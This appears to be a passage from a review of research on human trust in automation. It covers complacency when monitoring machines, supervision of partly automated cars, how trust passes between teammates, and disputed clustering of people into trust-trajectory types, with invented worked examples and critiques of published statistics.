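The conditions differed in the machine's schedule, not in the participants' personalities, so a disposition cannot explain the difference between them. The timing also counts against a purely dispositional account, because people inclined to neglect machines should neglect them from the start, but the difference took about 20 minutes to appear.

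The changes in reliability seem to have kept people watching. The number of failures they encountered cannot easily explain the result, because a routine that alternates between high and low reliability misses about as many malfunctions as the average of a constantly good routine and a constantly bad one. An effect of change also fits what Strickland and colleagues found in a different task, where many people's estimates of reliability were best described by a model that learns faster when the machine seems to have changed.

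Reliability still matters in its own right. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment from 1993, in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand. Drzakowski describes an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators of a simulated pasteurization plant checked an automatic pump more often when it had more faults.

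When participants in a study by Parasuraman and colleagues only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So they were able to notice failures and willing to look for them, but they missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A questionnaire about attitudes to automation would not measure this cause of complacency, because people can become busier without changing their opinion of a machine.

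However, the published comparison is between averages, so we can't tell from it whether everyone using a machine of constant reliability became a little less watchful or whether some people stopped looking while others carried on as before. Even a large average effect is compatible with large differences between people.

### How a lack of failures lowers attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a single model in which a person's tendency to become complacent depends partly on personality and attitudes and partly on how reliable and consistent the machine is. When the person has several tasks, this tendency shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones, leaving the person with a poorer understanding of what the machine is doing.

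When a person pays less attention to a machine, usually nothing bad happens, because the machine usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that this uneventful experience makes the person more careless, so their attention falls further. Noticing a failure makes them more watchful, but the less attention they pay, the fewer failures they notice, unless the consequences are impossible to miss.

Eye-tracking studies support the role of attention. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation errors in an air traffic control simulation had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. But when other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, they still missed failures. People can have a display in view and still miss a failure because they are thinking about something else.

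Checking a machine's outputs less often can make the machine look better. Suppose, for example, that a machine produces 200 outputs a week and 10% of them are wrong. Its users choose outputs to check at random and notice errors only in the ones they check.

| Share of outputs checked | Errors made | Errors seen | Apparent reliability if unchecked outputs count as correct | Reliability among checked outputs |
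|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 92% | 90% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 96% | 90% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 98% | 90% |

Each time users halve the share of outputs they check, they see half as many errors, so the machine appears more reliable even though its true reliability stays at 90%.

The illusion depends on how people count the outputs they did not check. Someone who finds eight errors in 80 checked outputs will overrate the machine if they compare those errors with its total output. If they compare them only with the 80 they checked, they will estimate 90% accuracy. Checking less would make that estimate less certain but would not systematically raise it. Like the habit of counting unclear outcomes as successes, a habit of counting unchecked outputs as successes could keep two people's levels of trust different even if they checked equally often.

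Complacency can therefore grow most where missed errors stay hidden for a long time. An operator who wasn't watching a pump still soon finds out that the tank has flooded, but a luggage screener who misses a knife in a bag may never learn of the mistake.

### Complacency in a network without a personality

In their 2000 paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky offered an explanation of complacency that does not depend on trust or a complacent disposition. Their connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience, learns which response goes with which state of the displays. While a machine handles a task, the right response to almost everything on its display is to do nothing, so the network gradually learns to do nothing. When the machine fails, the network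 is slow to produce the response needed to correct the fault.

Some invented numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose an operator working by hand has a 0.9 probability of responding to a fault. Automation then takes over, and each time it corrects a fault without help, the operator's probability of responding falls by 2% of its current value. After 100 such corrections, the probability is 0.12. The operator then returns to manual control, and each fault corrected by hand closes a tenth of the gap between the current probability and 1. After 20 manual corrections, the probability is back up to 0.89.

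This kind of recovery is the "adaptive recovery" in the title, and it suggests a practical remedy, which is to give people the task back from time to time. It also suggests that an operator who has just spent a shift working by hand will catch more of the controller's faults than an operator with the same character who has not, although both may say they trust the controller equally.

If a network without a personality can become complacent, then complacency does not require a complacent disposition, though people may still have one. For example, one operator's responses might weaken by 2% after each uneventful correction and another's by 1%. If that difference held across machines, researchers could reasonably call it a trait.

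Loss of practice alone cannot fully explain the results of the 1993 experiment either. In the invented example, operators lose the habit of responding while the machine succeeds and regain it while dealing with faults, so an alternating machine should leave them about halfway between a constantly good one and a constantly bad one. But people with the alternating machine did substantially better than people with constant ones. Noticing that the machine has changed seems to have an additional effect.

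### Watching a partly automated car

A driver in a partly automated car faces the same problem as the people in the flight simulation. At Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

*Trust rises, attention falls* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 drivers in Japan who had never used such a system. After a short briefing and a practice drive in a simulator, they supervised the automated car on a motorway for 15 minutes. At the end of the drive, the car in front braked harder than the automation could handle, and the drivers received an alert to take over. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 four times during the experiment.

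Average trust was 54 at the start, 58 after the briefing, 69 after the practice drive and 68 at the end. Experience with the car evidently raised trust, but nearly all of the increase came during the short practice drive. Either the 15 uneventful minutes that followed added nothing, or the emergency at the end reversed any gain.

Drivers whose trust rose more between the first and last ratings reported more mind-wandering during the drive (a correlation of .30, or about 9% of the variation). Drivers who regularly returned their gaze from the mirrors to the road ahead reported less (a correlation of −.33). These associations are consistent with trust and inattention increasing each other, but they do not establish it. Drivers answered a single question about mind-wandering, after the emergency. The gaze analysis covered only 24 seconds, nearly 12 minutes into the drive, so it cannot show whether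 anyone's attention fell as their trust grew.

The drivers' levels of trust did not converge much, even though they all supervised the same automation on the same route. Within the groups, the standard deviation of trust was about 19 points before the briefing and about 17 at the end. Fifteen minutes may have been too short for initial differences to fade, and some of the spread will reflect answering habits.

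The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Some drivers received a five-minute briefing on how the car's cameras and controls worked, some heard mainly about the system's limits, and some got only minimal instructions. Trust rose by similar amounts in all three groups, but the drivers who had learned how the system worked looked longer at the display that showed its status. They also took over faster than those who had heard about its limits, with a median of 2.1 seconds against 2.8. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the groups in the comparison of takeover times had only 14 to 21 people. Still, if a short explanation can change where people look without changing how much they trust a car, some differences in monitoring don't come from differences in trust.

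In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) looked for personality differences. They had 30 young men drive a simulator and brake to avoid obstacles. The simulator was fully automated in one block of trials, manual in the next and partly automated in the last. The men also filled in questionnaires on their personality, trust in other people and initial trust in the automation.

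The more men trusted other people, the more partial automation lengthened their braking times compared with manual driving. Trust in people accounted for 15% of the variation in this difference (p = .035). Yet the more trusting men had reported less initial trust in the automation. Tang and colleagues call them "wary but complacent" and suggest that they unconsciously treated the car as a teammate and left the work to it.

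The data only weakly support that interpretation. Of the study's 36 correlations between questionnaire scores and differences in performance, gaze or pupil size, four were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. Psychoticism, measured by the same questionnaires, correlated more strongly with the slowdown (.46) than trust in people did (.39). Everyone also used partial automation last, so the slower men may just have been more tired. And if trust in other people made men complacent, it should also have made them look less at the car's instruments, but it was almost unrelated to how much more they looked at the instruments under partial automation than under full automation (−.10).

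The men's initial trust in the automation did not significantly predict any of these differences. Tang and colleagues also found that changes in gaze, reaction time and the ability to tell real hazards from false alarms were almost unrelated to one another. If that holds in larger samples, a single complacency score will not predict all three well, because a driver can look often and still react slowly.

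### Does a disposition set the pace or the end point?

The experiment with constant and alternating automation explains why people become less watchful on average, while a disposition is supposed to explain why people in the same condition differ. Both explanations can be right, and Parasuraman and Manzey's model includes both. Lasting differences between people depend on where the disposition enters the process.

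Disposition may only affect how fast people become complacent. In the example based on Farrell and Lewandowsky's idea, an operator whose responses weaken by 1% after each uneventful correction has a 0.33 probability of responding to a fault after 100 corrections, while an operator whose responses weaken by 2% has a 0.12 probability. After 500 corrections, both probabilities are below 0.01. A difference in pace that matters a great deal during a one-hour experiment can therefore hardly matter after a year at the plant.

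The disposition could instead set the minimum share of outputs that a person checks. Suppose the share that people check each week equals their own minimum plus five times the share of all outputs in which they found an error the week before. The machine again gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and everyone starts by checking 80% because they have just finished training.

| Week | Minimum of 40% | Minimum of 20% | Minimum of 20%, half as quick to change |
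|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 80% | 43% | 53% |
| Long run | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The two users with a minimum of 20% settle at the same level, though the slower one takes longer to reach it. The users with different minimums end up 40 percentage points apart, twice the difference in their dispositions, because the one who checks less finds fewer errors and so sees less reason to check. If both learned about every error whether or not they had checked for it, they would settle at 90% and 70%, only 20 points apart.

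So in this example the process doubles the effect of the trait. It does not create a lasting difference on its own, because two users with the same minimum will end up checking equally often even if one begins at 80% and the other at 30%. A user whose minimum is zero will check half as much each week as the week before and soon stop almost entirely. If the machine got only 2% of its outputs wrong, the users with minimums of 40% and 20% would check much less, settling at about 44% and 22%.

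This arithmetic leads to a testable prediction. When trust propensity affects only initial trust, its correlation with trust should weaken as people gain experience. If a disposition to check too little has its effect by keeping errors hidden, its correlation with checking should strengthen, because people who check about equally after training gradually settle at different levels. Drzakowski made almost this comparison, expecting the link between complacency scores and disagreement with the detector to weaken during the task. The link grew slightly stronger in the second half, but the correlation over the whole task was zero, so this is hardly evidence for the prediction. A proper test would need a questionnaire about monitoring, a direct measure of where people look, and sessions long enough for their habits to settle.

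## How conversation between users narrows or widens differences in trust

The users described so far learned about their machines on their own. In a real plant, the operator who switched off the pump controller may eat lunch with the one who left it on, and hear that it has worked all month without a fault. Other people's reports also expose a user to successes and failures that the user did not observe.

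Reports from other users matter most to people who no longer see the automation at work. In the illustration based on Gao and Lee's equations, the locked-out user had a trust of 0.5 and would not try the automation again until that trust rose above 0.7. This user might talk regularly to the colleague who kept it on, whose trust is 0.8. If each conversation raises the user's trust by a quarter of the remaining gap, and they talk often enough that it doesn't drift back in between, the user will turn the automation on again after the fourth conversation.

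Two users who have both stopped using a system can only tell each other about its old faults. A whole department can therefore keep avoiding the system long after it has been repaired, while the department next door uses it happily.

### How judgements pass from person to person

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* introduced the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how one person judges a system and how that judgement reaches others. It distinguishes primary cues, which come from the system itself (such as an error on the screen), from secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of it (such as a colleague's complaint about the error or a certification label).

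In the model, each person forms a judgement from the available cues and then produces new cues for others. For example, a designer tests a system and publishes some results, which a certification body uses to decide whether to award a label. A manager sees the label and buys the system. Employees then judge it partly by how the manager and their colleagues talk about it, and their complaints may eventually lead the designer to change it.

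Information can get lost or distorted as people pass it on. If a designer reports a system's overall accuracy but not how many real cases it misses, people who rely on the report can't take the missed cases into account. People also judge by their own standards. One operator may call a pump controller trustworthy because it never lets the tank overflow, while a colleague cares more about whether it keeps the temperature steady. According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, even an honest and accurate report can lead to misplaced trust if the colleague assumes that they have the same standards.

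Another risk is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator sees a fault and mentions it to two colleagues, who each mention it to a fourth person. This person starts with totals of 8 and 2 in the Beta model and has a failure weight of 1. If they think there were two faults, their trust falls from 0.80 to 0.67, rather than to 0.73 as it would if they knew both stories were about the same fault.

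Secondary cues can narrow or widen differences in initial trust, depending on how many people they reach. A certification label reaches every user, but a senior manager's reluctance to adopt a system is a cue only for people in that organisation. Even a widely published test result may have limited influence, because research cited in the paper suggests that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. The model is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much any of these effects narrows or widens differences in trust.

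### When talking brings people together

Conversation can reduce a difference in trust that comes from a trait. For example, two people might use a machine that is right 80% of the time. Both move their trust 5% of the way towards 1 after each success, but after a failure one moves 10% of the way towards 0 and the other 20%. If they never talk, their trust averages 0.67 and 0.50 in the long run. If each also moves 5% of the way towards the other's trust after every outcome, the averages become 0.61 and 0.54.

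The gap in trust between the two users has shrunk from 0.17 to 0.07, although neither has become more or less forgiving. Laboratory studies of people working alone could therefore overstate how much the same trait would separate people who work side by side. The gap persists because each new failure widens it again.

This assumes that people listen to those who disagree with them. Suppose instead that four operators trust a controller at 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and each adopts the average trust level of everyone within 0.3 of their own, including themselves. The first two settle at 0.85 and the other two at 0.35. Conversation has removed the differences within each pair, but the two operators in the middle, who started 0.40 apart, are now 0.50 apart. If all four had listened to everyone, they would have agreed on 0.60.

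Such a split should not last if everyone keeps watching the controller and learns from it in the same way, because its record will move both pairs towards the same level of trust. The split can last if the sceptical pair stops using the controller, or if neither pair can tell when the controller has made a mistake.

### Experiments on the spread of trust between people

People form opinions of machines from what their partners tell them. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 participants worked in pairs of friends or strangers on a simulated threat-detection task. Over 15 sessions, each pair worked with two drones of varying reliability, whose suggestions they could accept or reject. Participants rated their trust both in drones they had worked with directly and in drones they had experienced only through their partner.

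Trust in the drones spread between partners, whether they were friends or strangers. The researchers had expected familiarity to affect how much it spread, but found no significant difference between the two groups, even though friends trusted each other substantially more. This may be because trusting a friend to be loyal is different from trusting the friend's judgement of a drone. The study's 32 pairs may also have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

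*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience and an observational study in which participants had incentives and interacted with an AI that had a physical body. In both, the human teammate's view of the AI strongly predicted the participant's own view or behaviour. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

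Two teammates who watch the same AI may reach the same conclusion separately, so their agreement doesn't always mean that one influenced the other. But if that were the whole explanation, their agreement shouldn't depend on whether they trust each other. The relationship vanishes when they don't, which suggests that teammates do influence each other, unless people in the observational study thought less of a teammate because they disagreed about the AI.

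These results can be reconciled. The strangers in the drone experiment had no particular reason to doubt each other, so they may have trusted their partners' reports enough to use them, and the extra trust between friends may have added little. If so, people discount reports from someone they distrust but give little extra weight to reports from someone they like.

Group membership may also matter. Duan and colleagues studied how trust and distrust spread across connected teams of people and AI systems. Participants showed favouritism towards their own group and bias against outsiders in how much they trusted whoever was spreading trust or distrust. If people also discount what outsiders say about a machine, teams could end up like the two pairs of operators, with agreement within each team and a lasting gap between teams.

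Researchers can test whether one person's attitude affects another's by controlling what the first person says. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a human teammate, who was secretly a confederate trained to express high, neutral or low trust. Participants could not have caused the confederate's attitude, whereas in observational studies of real teammates, either person may have influenced the other.

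The researchers looked for signs that trust was spreading by examining lexical alignment, the tendency of people in conversation to use the same words. They link lower trust to more alignment, which they interpret as a response to uncertainty. However, word choice is an indirect measure of trust. A participant might repeat a sceptical teammate's words to understand or placate that teammate, and still trust the AI as much as before.

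### Renata and Lee's simulated teams

All these experiments concern how trust passes from one person to another. Renata and Lee ask what happens to a whole team over many such exchanges. They built an agent-based model, a computer simulation that represents each team member separately and lets the members affect one another. The model is discrete-event, meaning it moves from one event to the next, and stochastic, meaning chance plays a part.

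In Renata and Lee's model, a team member's trust in the automation depends on their own experience with it, on conversations in the team and on turn-taking, whereas earlier models of this kind considered only a person's past interactions with the automation. The simulated members' trust did not converge over time.

An example shows how turn-taking can matter. Suppose three crew members trust a system at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each speaks once, and after each turn the two listeners' trust moves halfway towards the speaker's current level.

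| | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Optimist speaks first, sceptic last | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Sceptic speaks first, optimist last | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The crew members come to agree in both cases, but the level of trust they agree on depends on who spoke first. In Renata and Lee's terms, this process is convergent within a crew but contingent between crews. Two crews of the same kinds of people could therefore end up 0.30 apart before anyone had used the system.

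In their own result, the trust of members of the same team also stayed apart. The averaging in the table cannot produce that gap, which requires something that keeps separating people, such as different experiences with the automation. A persistent gap is also not enough to show that a process is contingent. As in the delta rule example, chance can keep two people's trust apart at most moments while the order between them keeps changing. If the process is contingent, a small early event should still affect, much later, who trusts the system more.

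According to Renata and Lee, most researchers have assumed that trust in automation converges, both for individuals and for teams, but have usually studied it for only hours or days. That may be too short to show what would happen on a long mission such as deep space exploration. If a gap in trust of 0.05 grew by 1% a day, the change would be hardly noticeable after three days, but the gap would reach 0.37 after 200 days. In a short study, an early gap that would later fade can also look like divergence.

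Renata and Lee report that the divergence in their simulation is consistent with data from human participants. This gives the model only limited support, because a lasting difference in how people respond to failures could also keep their trust at different levels.

Users' trust can diverge even when they don't talk to each other. Li's (2023) dissertation, *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, reports an experiment in which 24 people each managed the air supply of a simulated space station with the help of a conversational assistant. Over about four hours across two days, they made decisions with a highly reliable version and a less reliable one, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

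Average trust was 5.78 (standard deviation 0.86) with the reliable version and 4.37 (standard deviation 1.44) with the unreliable one. Some people's trust stayed steady while other people's dropped dramatically. Limited room at the top of the scale may again explain part of the difference in spread. But large differences appeared within a few hours, among participants who had no human teammates to influence them.

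Li suggests that too much or too little trust could spread through a team like a contagion, and that researchers could study this with epidemiological models of how people become infected and recover. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a sceptic and an enthusiast who talk can each change the other's mind, whereas a healthy person cannot cure a sick one that way.

Researchers have observed in people that trust spreads between partners and that individuals' trust in the same assistant diverges. So far, only simulations support the idea that conversation itself leads otherwise similar teams to different levels of trust. Testing it would require many teams, because a single team that ends up sceptical might simply have had sceptical members. Researchers would also need to record each member's trust, because a team average of 0.6 could mean that everyone trusts the system moderately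 or that half the team trusts it at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush propose in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that trust in AI has to be studied in the team as well as in the individual, including how widely it varies among members.

For long missions, Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or displays that give the whole team the same feedback about the automation. A shared display gives everyone the same primary cues, so it reduces differences in exposure even between people who never talk. A debrief instead passes on secondary cues, and if the most senior person always speaks first, the team may adopt that person's mistake.

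## Whether people fall into distinct types of trust trajectory

Average trust can hide a split within a team or changes in one person's trust over time. Two people may both average 0.5 over 100 trials, one by staying at 0.5 and the other by swinging between 0.9 and 0.1. Several groups of researchers have therefore sorted people by the whole course of their trust, and each has described two or three types. Distinct types would support the trait account if people belonged to them before using the system, because a questionnaire might then identify who would come to distrust it. So far, the evidence that people's trust follows different courses is much stronger than the evidence that those courses fall into distinct types.

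### Sorting people by the course of their trust

The three types that recur most often come from Guo and Yang. They noticed that some of their 39 participants' trust swung too widely for the Beta model and that four people almost always reported very low trust. They then chose two measures to separate these patterns.

One is the root mean square error, which measures how far a person's ratings were from the model's predictions. It is the square root of the average squared gap across trials, so a few large misses count for more than many small ones. The other is the average logarithm of trust. Logarithms stretch the bottom of the scale, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and people who report almost no trust stand out.

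Each person becomes a point on a chart with these two measures as its axes, and a procedure called k-means clustering divides the points into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The procedure starts with k provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until nobody changes group. Extra groups always leave people closer to their centres, so Guo and Yang used the "elbow rule", which means stopping where another group would help much less than the last one did. They stopped at three:

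- Bayesian decision makers, whose trust the Beta model predicts well and who are not constantly distrustful
- disbelievers, whose trust stays very low
- oscillators, whose trust fluctuates so much that the model predicts it badly

The names are more specific than the measures justify. Someone who gives a rating of 0.7 after every trial, whatever the machine does, fits the Beta model almost perfectly and would count as a Bayesian decision maker despite learning nothing. An oscillator may be learning by a consistent rule that the Beta model cannot represent. For example, if a person follows the delta rule and moves their trust 40% of the way toward each outcome of a machine that is right 66% of the time, their trust will fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.24, but anyone who knew the rule could predict every rating from the outcomes.

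### The same three types in new experiments

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had 45 people search 100 houses in a simulated town with advice from a drone. At each house, the drone recommended either sending in an armoured robot, which was safe but slow, or entering directly, which was fast but would injure the soldier if there was a threat inside. People rated their trust after every house. K-means clustering on the same two measures again grouped them into Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators. The oscillators reported more frustration afterwards than the Bayesian decision makers, though frustration could be a cause or a result of fluctuating trust.

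The largest study of the three types is Chung and Yang's *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*. Its 130 participants did much the same drone task as the people in Guo and Yang's data, and also rated their trust after each of 100 trials. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, and participants could follow it without checking or switch displays to check the drones' photographs. The detector was right 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

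Of the 130 people, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly, so the types differed in behaviour as well as in ratings.

All three types appeared at every level of reliability, but this is weak evidence that type depends on the person and not on the machine. Chung and Yang ran k-means separately at each level, and k-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for. If the five levels had equal numbers of people, each had about 26, with an average of only five disbelievers and three oscillators.

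Disbelief may also have been reasonable. At the 62% level, only eight of the detector's 44 "Danger" messages were correct, although 54 of its 56 "Clear" messages were. At the 70% level, 40 of 60 "Danger" messages were correct. A person at the 62% level who based their rating mainly on the alarms had good reason to report low trust, and one who checked the photographs after every alarm would have seen the false alarms most clearly. Disbelief and checking could therefore reinforce each other without any lasting difference in character between people.

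### Rival sets of types

Other researchers have measured trust trajectories differently and found different types. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed people online a recording of a simulated automated car passing through ten intersections. The car braked late and hard at some of them. Participants rated their trust after each intersection and could press a key to show that they wanted to take over.

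The researchers described each of 138 people with 12 measures, such as initial trust, how fast trust fell after the car braked badly and how fast it recovered. K-means clustering then divided the people into two groups. The 102 "confident" people started with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more trust during the recovery than the 36 "sceptical" people.

However, the car braked badly at two of the ten intersections for some of these people and at four for others, and the researchers sorted both groups into types in a single analysis. Some of the sceptics may have trusted the car less simply because they saw it brake badly more often.

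*On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) also describes two groups, "Followers" with a high propensity to trust automation and "Preservers" with a low one. It sorts people by fitting models in which trust is a hidden state. Propensity here describes what people did during the task, not a trait measured beforehand.

Williams and colleagues had participants supervise a team of search robots, then grouped them by how strongly their trust carried over from one moment to the next after good and after bad performance. They settled on three groups because a fourth would have contained only one person. The smallest group had about four members. In the model they fitted to the "pessimistic" group, trust falls slightly when the robots perform better, and it is hard to believe that a third of all users respond this way.

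| Study | Basis for sorting | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | Fit to the Beta model and average log trust | Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers, oscillators |
| Bhat and colleagues | The same two measures | The same three |
| Chung and Yang | The same two measures | The same three (70%, 19% and 11%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 measures of trust before and after errors | Confident (74%), sceptical (26%) |
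| *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* | Models with trust as a hidden state | Followers, Preservers |
| Williams and colleagues | Persistence of trust after good and bad performance | Ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%), optimistic (8%) |

Studies that use similar measures find similar groups. If people are clustered by how high and how predictable their trust is, k-means will tend to separate those whose trust is steady and high, steady and low, or unsteady. No study in the table shows that the people one scheme calls disbelievers are the same people another would call sceptical or pessimistic.

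### Would clustering find types where there are none?

K-means divides a continuum as readily as it separates real groups. Suppose people's average trust is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no distinct types. With two groups, k-means splits the range at 0.5 and puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75. The total squared distance between people and their centres falls to 25% of its one-group value. With three groups it falls to 11%, and with four to 6%. A researcher who plotted these numbers would see an elbow at two or three groups. Yet the two-group split would assign people at 0.49 and 0.51 to different "types" and people at 0.01 and 0.49 to the same one.

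Liu and colleagues chose two groups because two gave the highest silhouette score, 0.45. The score compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means people lie on the border between them. The evenly spread people in the example would score 0.63 if split in half. A score of 0.45 therefore doesn't establish that the groups are real, but it doesn't rule them out either, because scores tend to be lower when researchers combine several measures, as Liu and colleagues did.

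Liu and colleagues also report that their groups differed significantly on all 12 measures. But they used those same measures to form the groups, and any sensible way of dividing people along a continuum would produce large differences of this kind.

Their strongest evidence is that using separate models for the two groups reduced the error in predicting trust by 29% or 31%, depending on the kind of model. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style reduced it by at most 11%. This could help a designer who can't fit a model to every driver. However, the researchers sorted people using ratings from the whole drive, including ratings that the models then had to predict. Grouping people also reduces error when they vary along a continuum, because a group of high trusters varies less than the whole population does. Researchers could show that types exist only if a model with separate groups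 predicted new ratings better than a model in which people differ by degree.

### Personality differences between the types

Even if the boundaries between the groups are arbitrary, personality could affect where a person falls. Before the experiment, Chung and Yang measured 28 characteristics that earlier research had linked to trust in machines. Seven differed significantly between the three types.

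| Average score | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations of automation (out of 5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 | .008 |
| Expected benefit to one's own performance (out of 7) | 5.73 | 5.24 | 6.07 | .010 |
| Support for traditional gender roles (out of 5) | 1.81 | 1.68 | 2.38 | .02 |
| Positive mood (out of 5) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.37 | .019 |
| Intellect (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.57 | 4.23 | .029 |
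| Neuroticism (out of 5) | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 | .046 |
| Extraversion (out of 5) | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 | .050 |

With 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average, so finding seven suggests that some of the differences are real. It is harder to tell which ones, because none of the seven p-values comes close to the .0018 threshold required by a Bonferroni correction, the standard strict adjustment for multiple comparisons.

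Replication is a better guide. In the earlier experiment by Bhat and colleagues, the types differed in extraversion, agreeableness and high expectations. The differences in extraversion and high expectations reappeared among the 130, where disbelievers were again less extraverted than oscillators and expected less of automation than both other types. The difference in agreeableness did not replicate. Bhat and colleagues also measured neuroticism but found no significant difference. Both experiments came from the same laboratory at the University of Michigan and mostly involved people in their early twenties, so the two findings were replicated on a different task but with similar people.

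Several traits that should matter if stable traits explain differences in trust did not distinguish the types. General propensity to trust automation was not among the seven that did, although the difference had been marginal in the earlier experiment (p = .06). Nor was all-or-none thinking, although other research had found that it predicted loss of trust after errors.

The result for high expectations doesn't depend on people falling into distinct types. Disbelievers are by definition people with low average trust, so comparing them with Bayesian decision makers is close to testing whether people who expect less of automation trust it less. The difference in expectations between the two groups is also modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Bayesian decision maker would have higher expectations than a randomly chosen disbeliever about 66% of the time, compared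 with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

Answering habits may explain part of the oscillators' profile. They had the highest average on six of the seven characteristics, and some of them may prefer the upper end of any scale, or move a trust slider further than other people would for the same change in trust. But their neuroticism score was the lowest of the three groups, so a preference for high numbers can't fully explain the profile.

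### Predicting type from a questionnaire

*Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* then uses a decision tree to predict each person's type from the seven characteristics. The study's final journal version is Chung and Yang's *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2026). The tree was 70.0% accurate. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, without using the questionnaires, would be equally accurate, because 91 of the 130 people were of that type.

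The researchers built the tree using 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%, or 26 people. But the reported accuracy of 70.0% is impossible with 26 people, since 18 correct classifications would give 69.2% and 19 would give 73.1%. The tree also identified 88% of the disbelievers and 100% of the oscillators, which fits 22 out of 25 and 14 out of 14. The figures therefore seem to cover all 130 people, including the 104 used to build the tree.

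| Correct predictions | Always guess the largest group | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers (91) | 91 | 55 |
| Disbelievers (25) | 0 | 22 |
| Oscillators (14) | 0 | 14 |
| Everyone (130) | 91 | 91 |

The tree found nearly all the disbelievers and oscillators, but it also mislabelled 36 Bayesian decision makers, so only about half the people it put in those two groups belonged there. On average it identified 83% of each type, compared with 33% for always guessing the largest group.

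These results would be impressive if the tree had achieved them on new people, but a decision tree can partly reflect peculiarities of the cases used to build it. The researchers also picked the seven characteristics because, among all 130 participants, they differed between the types, so even the 26 people they set aside had influenced the tree.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because some of the groups are small. The researchers instead tuned the tree to maximise a weighted F1 score, which combines how many members of each type the tree finds with how many of its labels for that type are correct. The score weights each type by its size, so it favours the largest group. The researchers don't mention balancing the classes, for instance by giving rare types extra weight, although the tree's errors look like those of a model trained that way.

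### Personality and changing trust

Researchers can also relate personality to changes in trust without sorting people into types. In *Trust in machines*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) had people fly a simulated aircraft alongside four AI-controlled drones. Eighty participants used an ordinary computer, and 87 others used virtual reality. Participants answered one question about their trust in the drones after a training session and again after the mission.

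More extraverted people started with more trust in both groups, with a correlation of .32 both on the computer and in virtual reality. After the mission, the correlations were .19 on the computer and .03 in virtual reality. Extraversion seems to have affected initial trust more than trust after the mission.

Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, showed the reverse pattern on the computer. It was almost unrelated to initial trust (−.07) but correlated at .29 with trust after the mission, and it still predicted later trust when the researchers controlled for initial trust. This is what we would expect if the trait affects how people respond to experience, and it also fits the disbelievers' high neuroticism. But in virtual reality, the correlation with later trust was only .05.

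Zhu and colleagues suggest that virtual reality may be so absorbing that it masks the effects of personality. But the groups also differed in sex and education. Women made up 78% of the computer group and 47% of the virtual reality group, and most of the computer group were undergraduates, while most of the virtual reality group were graduate students. With five traits, two trust ratings and two groups, one of the results could easily be due to chance.

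*Authorship Drift* (2026) examines people who wrote with the help of a large language model. Their trust in the model rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their self-confidence fell on average, but it fell less in people with more trust. Individuals varied widely around these averages. Some lost self-confidence and others recovered it, but people on the three main trajectories had not differed significantly in self-confidence at the start. Initial self-confidence therefore did not explain which trajectory people followed, although a personality trait that the researchers did not compare still might.

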